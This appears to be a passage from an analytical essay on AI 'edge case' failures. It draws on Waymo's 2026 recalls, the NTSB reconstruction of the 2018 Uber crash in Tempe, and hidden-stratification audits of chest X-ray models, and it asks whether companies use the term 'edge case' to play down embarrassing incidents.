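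The freeway problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions. One robotaxi also briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

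On 30 November Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and the other was because the cars didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo doesn't yet have a remedy for the second problem.

Staying off freeways prevents the failure completely, without anyone having to understand it, but a company can avoid a situation this way only if it is rare. The equivalent for school buses would have been to stop driving while children travel to and from school, as the Austin district demanded. The hours the district specified added up to more than eight a day, so Waymo would have lost much of its business there.

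### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been travelling at about 70 km/h. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
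|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Other object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 70 km/h, a gentle deceleration of about 1.9 m/s² would have been enough if the car had started braking 5.2 seconds before the impact. Starting 1.2 seconds before, it would have needed about 8 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres.

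Three design choices delayed the software's response. It couldn't classify her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could treat a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. Once it detected the danger, it waited one second before reacting, a delay Uber had added to avoid hard braking for false alarms.

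The car also had a safety operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to catch the system's mistakes, but as in Austin, the human check failed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

People cross roads away from crosswalks every day. A woman doing so at night while pushing a bicycle is less common, but a designer could easily have thought of it. The failure fits what the 2024 review calls misspecification. Training on more pictures of pedestrians would probably have helped little as long as the design ruled out the right answer.

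Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The result supports the explanation, because the same sensor data led to a different outcome once the design had changed. It doesn't show how the new software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely.

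### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Incident records describe failures but usually don't include the number of successes, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Auditors of a medical model test it on a fixed set of images, so they can calculate a failure rate for each group of patients if someone has identified the groups.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It means that a single label covers several kinds of case, and a good average conceals poor results on one of them. Their best-known example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible in the image. The dataset labels the collapsed lung but not the drain.

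The researchers labelled the drains and measured the AUROC for each group. The AUROC here is the chance that the model scores an image with a collapsed lung higher than one without.

| Images with a collapsed lung | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The model ranked the two images in the wrong order 6 percent of the time when there was a drain and 23 percent of the time when there wasn't, probably because it had partly learned to detect drains. This makes it least reliable for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

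Collapsed lungs without drains aren't rare in hospitals, since the lung collapses before the drain is inserted, but they are harder to find in a collection of X-rays taken largely during treatment. Adding more images from the same source would add more drains and might strengthen the model's reliance on them. The developers would need images from before treatment, just as Young's model needed data from the right place.

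Some audits use groups that hospitals already record. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, tested models on chest X-rays from five datasets. Compared with radiologists, the models more often missed disease in women and in Black patients, and even more often in Black women. An audit that checked sex and race separately could have underestimated the problem for Black women. It would also have missed the chest drains, because having a drain is not a demographic category.

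Both audits tested models on stored images, so they don't show how many patients were harmed. A doctor who also looks at the X-ray may notice what the model missed, or may trust the model and look less carefully.

### The cases side by side

The table lists each case's rarity in the world, novelty to the model, relevance and likely origin. The origins are all inferred, though the evidence for Tempe is much stronger than for the other cases.

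| Case | Rarity | Novelty | Relevance | Likely origin | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Common | Probably low | High | New predictions combined with a rule about blocking buses | Failures per encounter; cause of the violations after the repair |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Common | Unknown | High | Doubt about the signals and a wrong human answer | What the assistant saw; the car's own estimate |
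| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Fairly common | Unknown | High | Unknown | Why the problem returned after a recall |
| Pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | Common | People on foot familiar, but not expected there | High | Design assumptions and discarded positions | How often the same faults had caused near misses |
| Collapsed lung without a drain | Common in hospitals, scarcer in the data | Partly familiar | High | Shortcut based on drains | Effect on patients |

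None of these situations is rare, but common failures are more likely to attract attention, so we can't conclude that most corner cases are common. A car's failure in a situation that occurs once every ten million miles may never reach a regulator, let alone form a pattern that justifies a recall.

### Is "edge case" an excuse?

The evidence here only partly supports Koopman's charge that companies use the term to play down embarrassing incidents. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention edge cases. It names a specific fault, gives the date of the release that introduced it and describes an event that Waymo's own monitoring found. In the local news coverage, the radio station Talk1370 wrote of "edge-case" failures when it listed the school buses alongside a car that drove past lowered railway barriers.

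Waymo has defended itself mainly with averages. It begins its statement to FOX 7 Austin by claiming that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If true, this is a strong argument for allowing robotaxis at all. But it can't show that they are safe around school buses, just as a good average AUROC couldn't show that the X-ray model recognised untreated patients.

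The recall report also states that no collisions occurred and that the cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus, which matters because a car that detects a child can brake. Koopman replies to such arguments that "getting lucky doesn't scale". By the rule of three, a few dozen recorded violations without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate as high as roughly one in ten passes, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that a growing fleet is safe.

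Tempe's police chief gave the clearest example of the excuse, though in different words. The day after the crash, the chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult for a human or a computer to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. But the car's radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.
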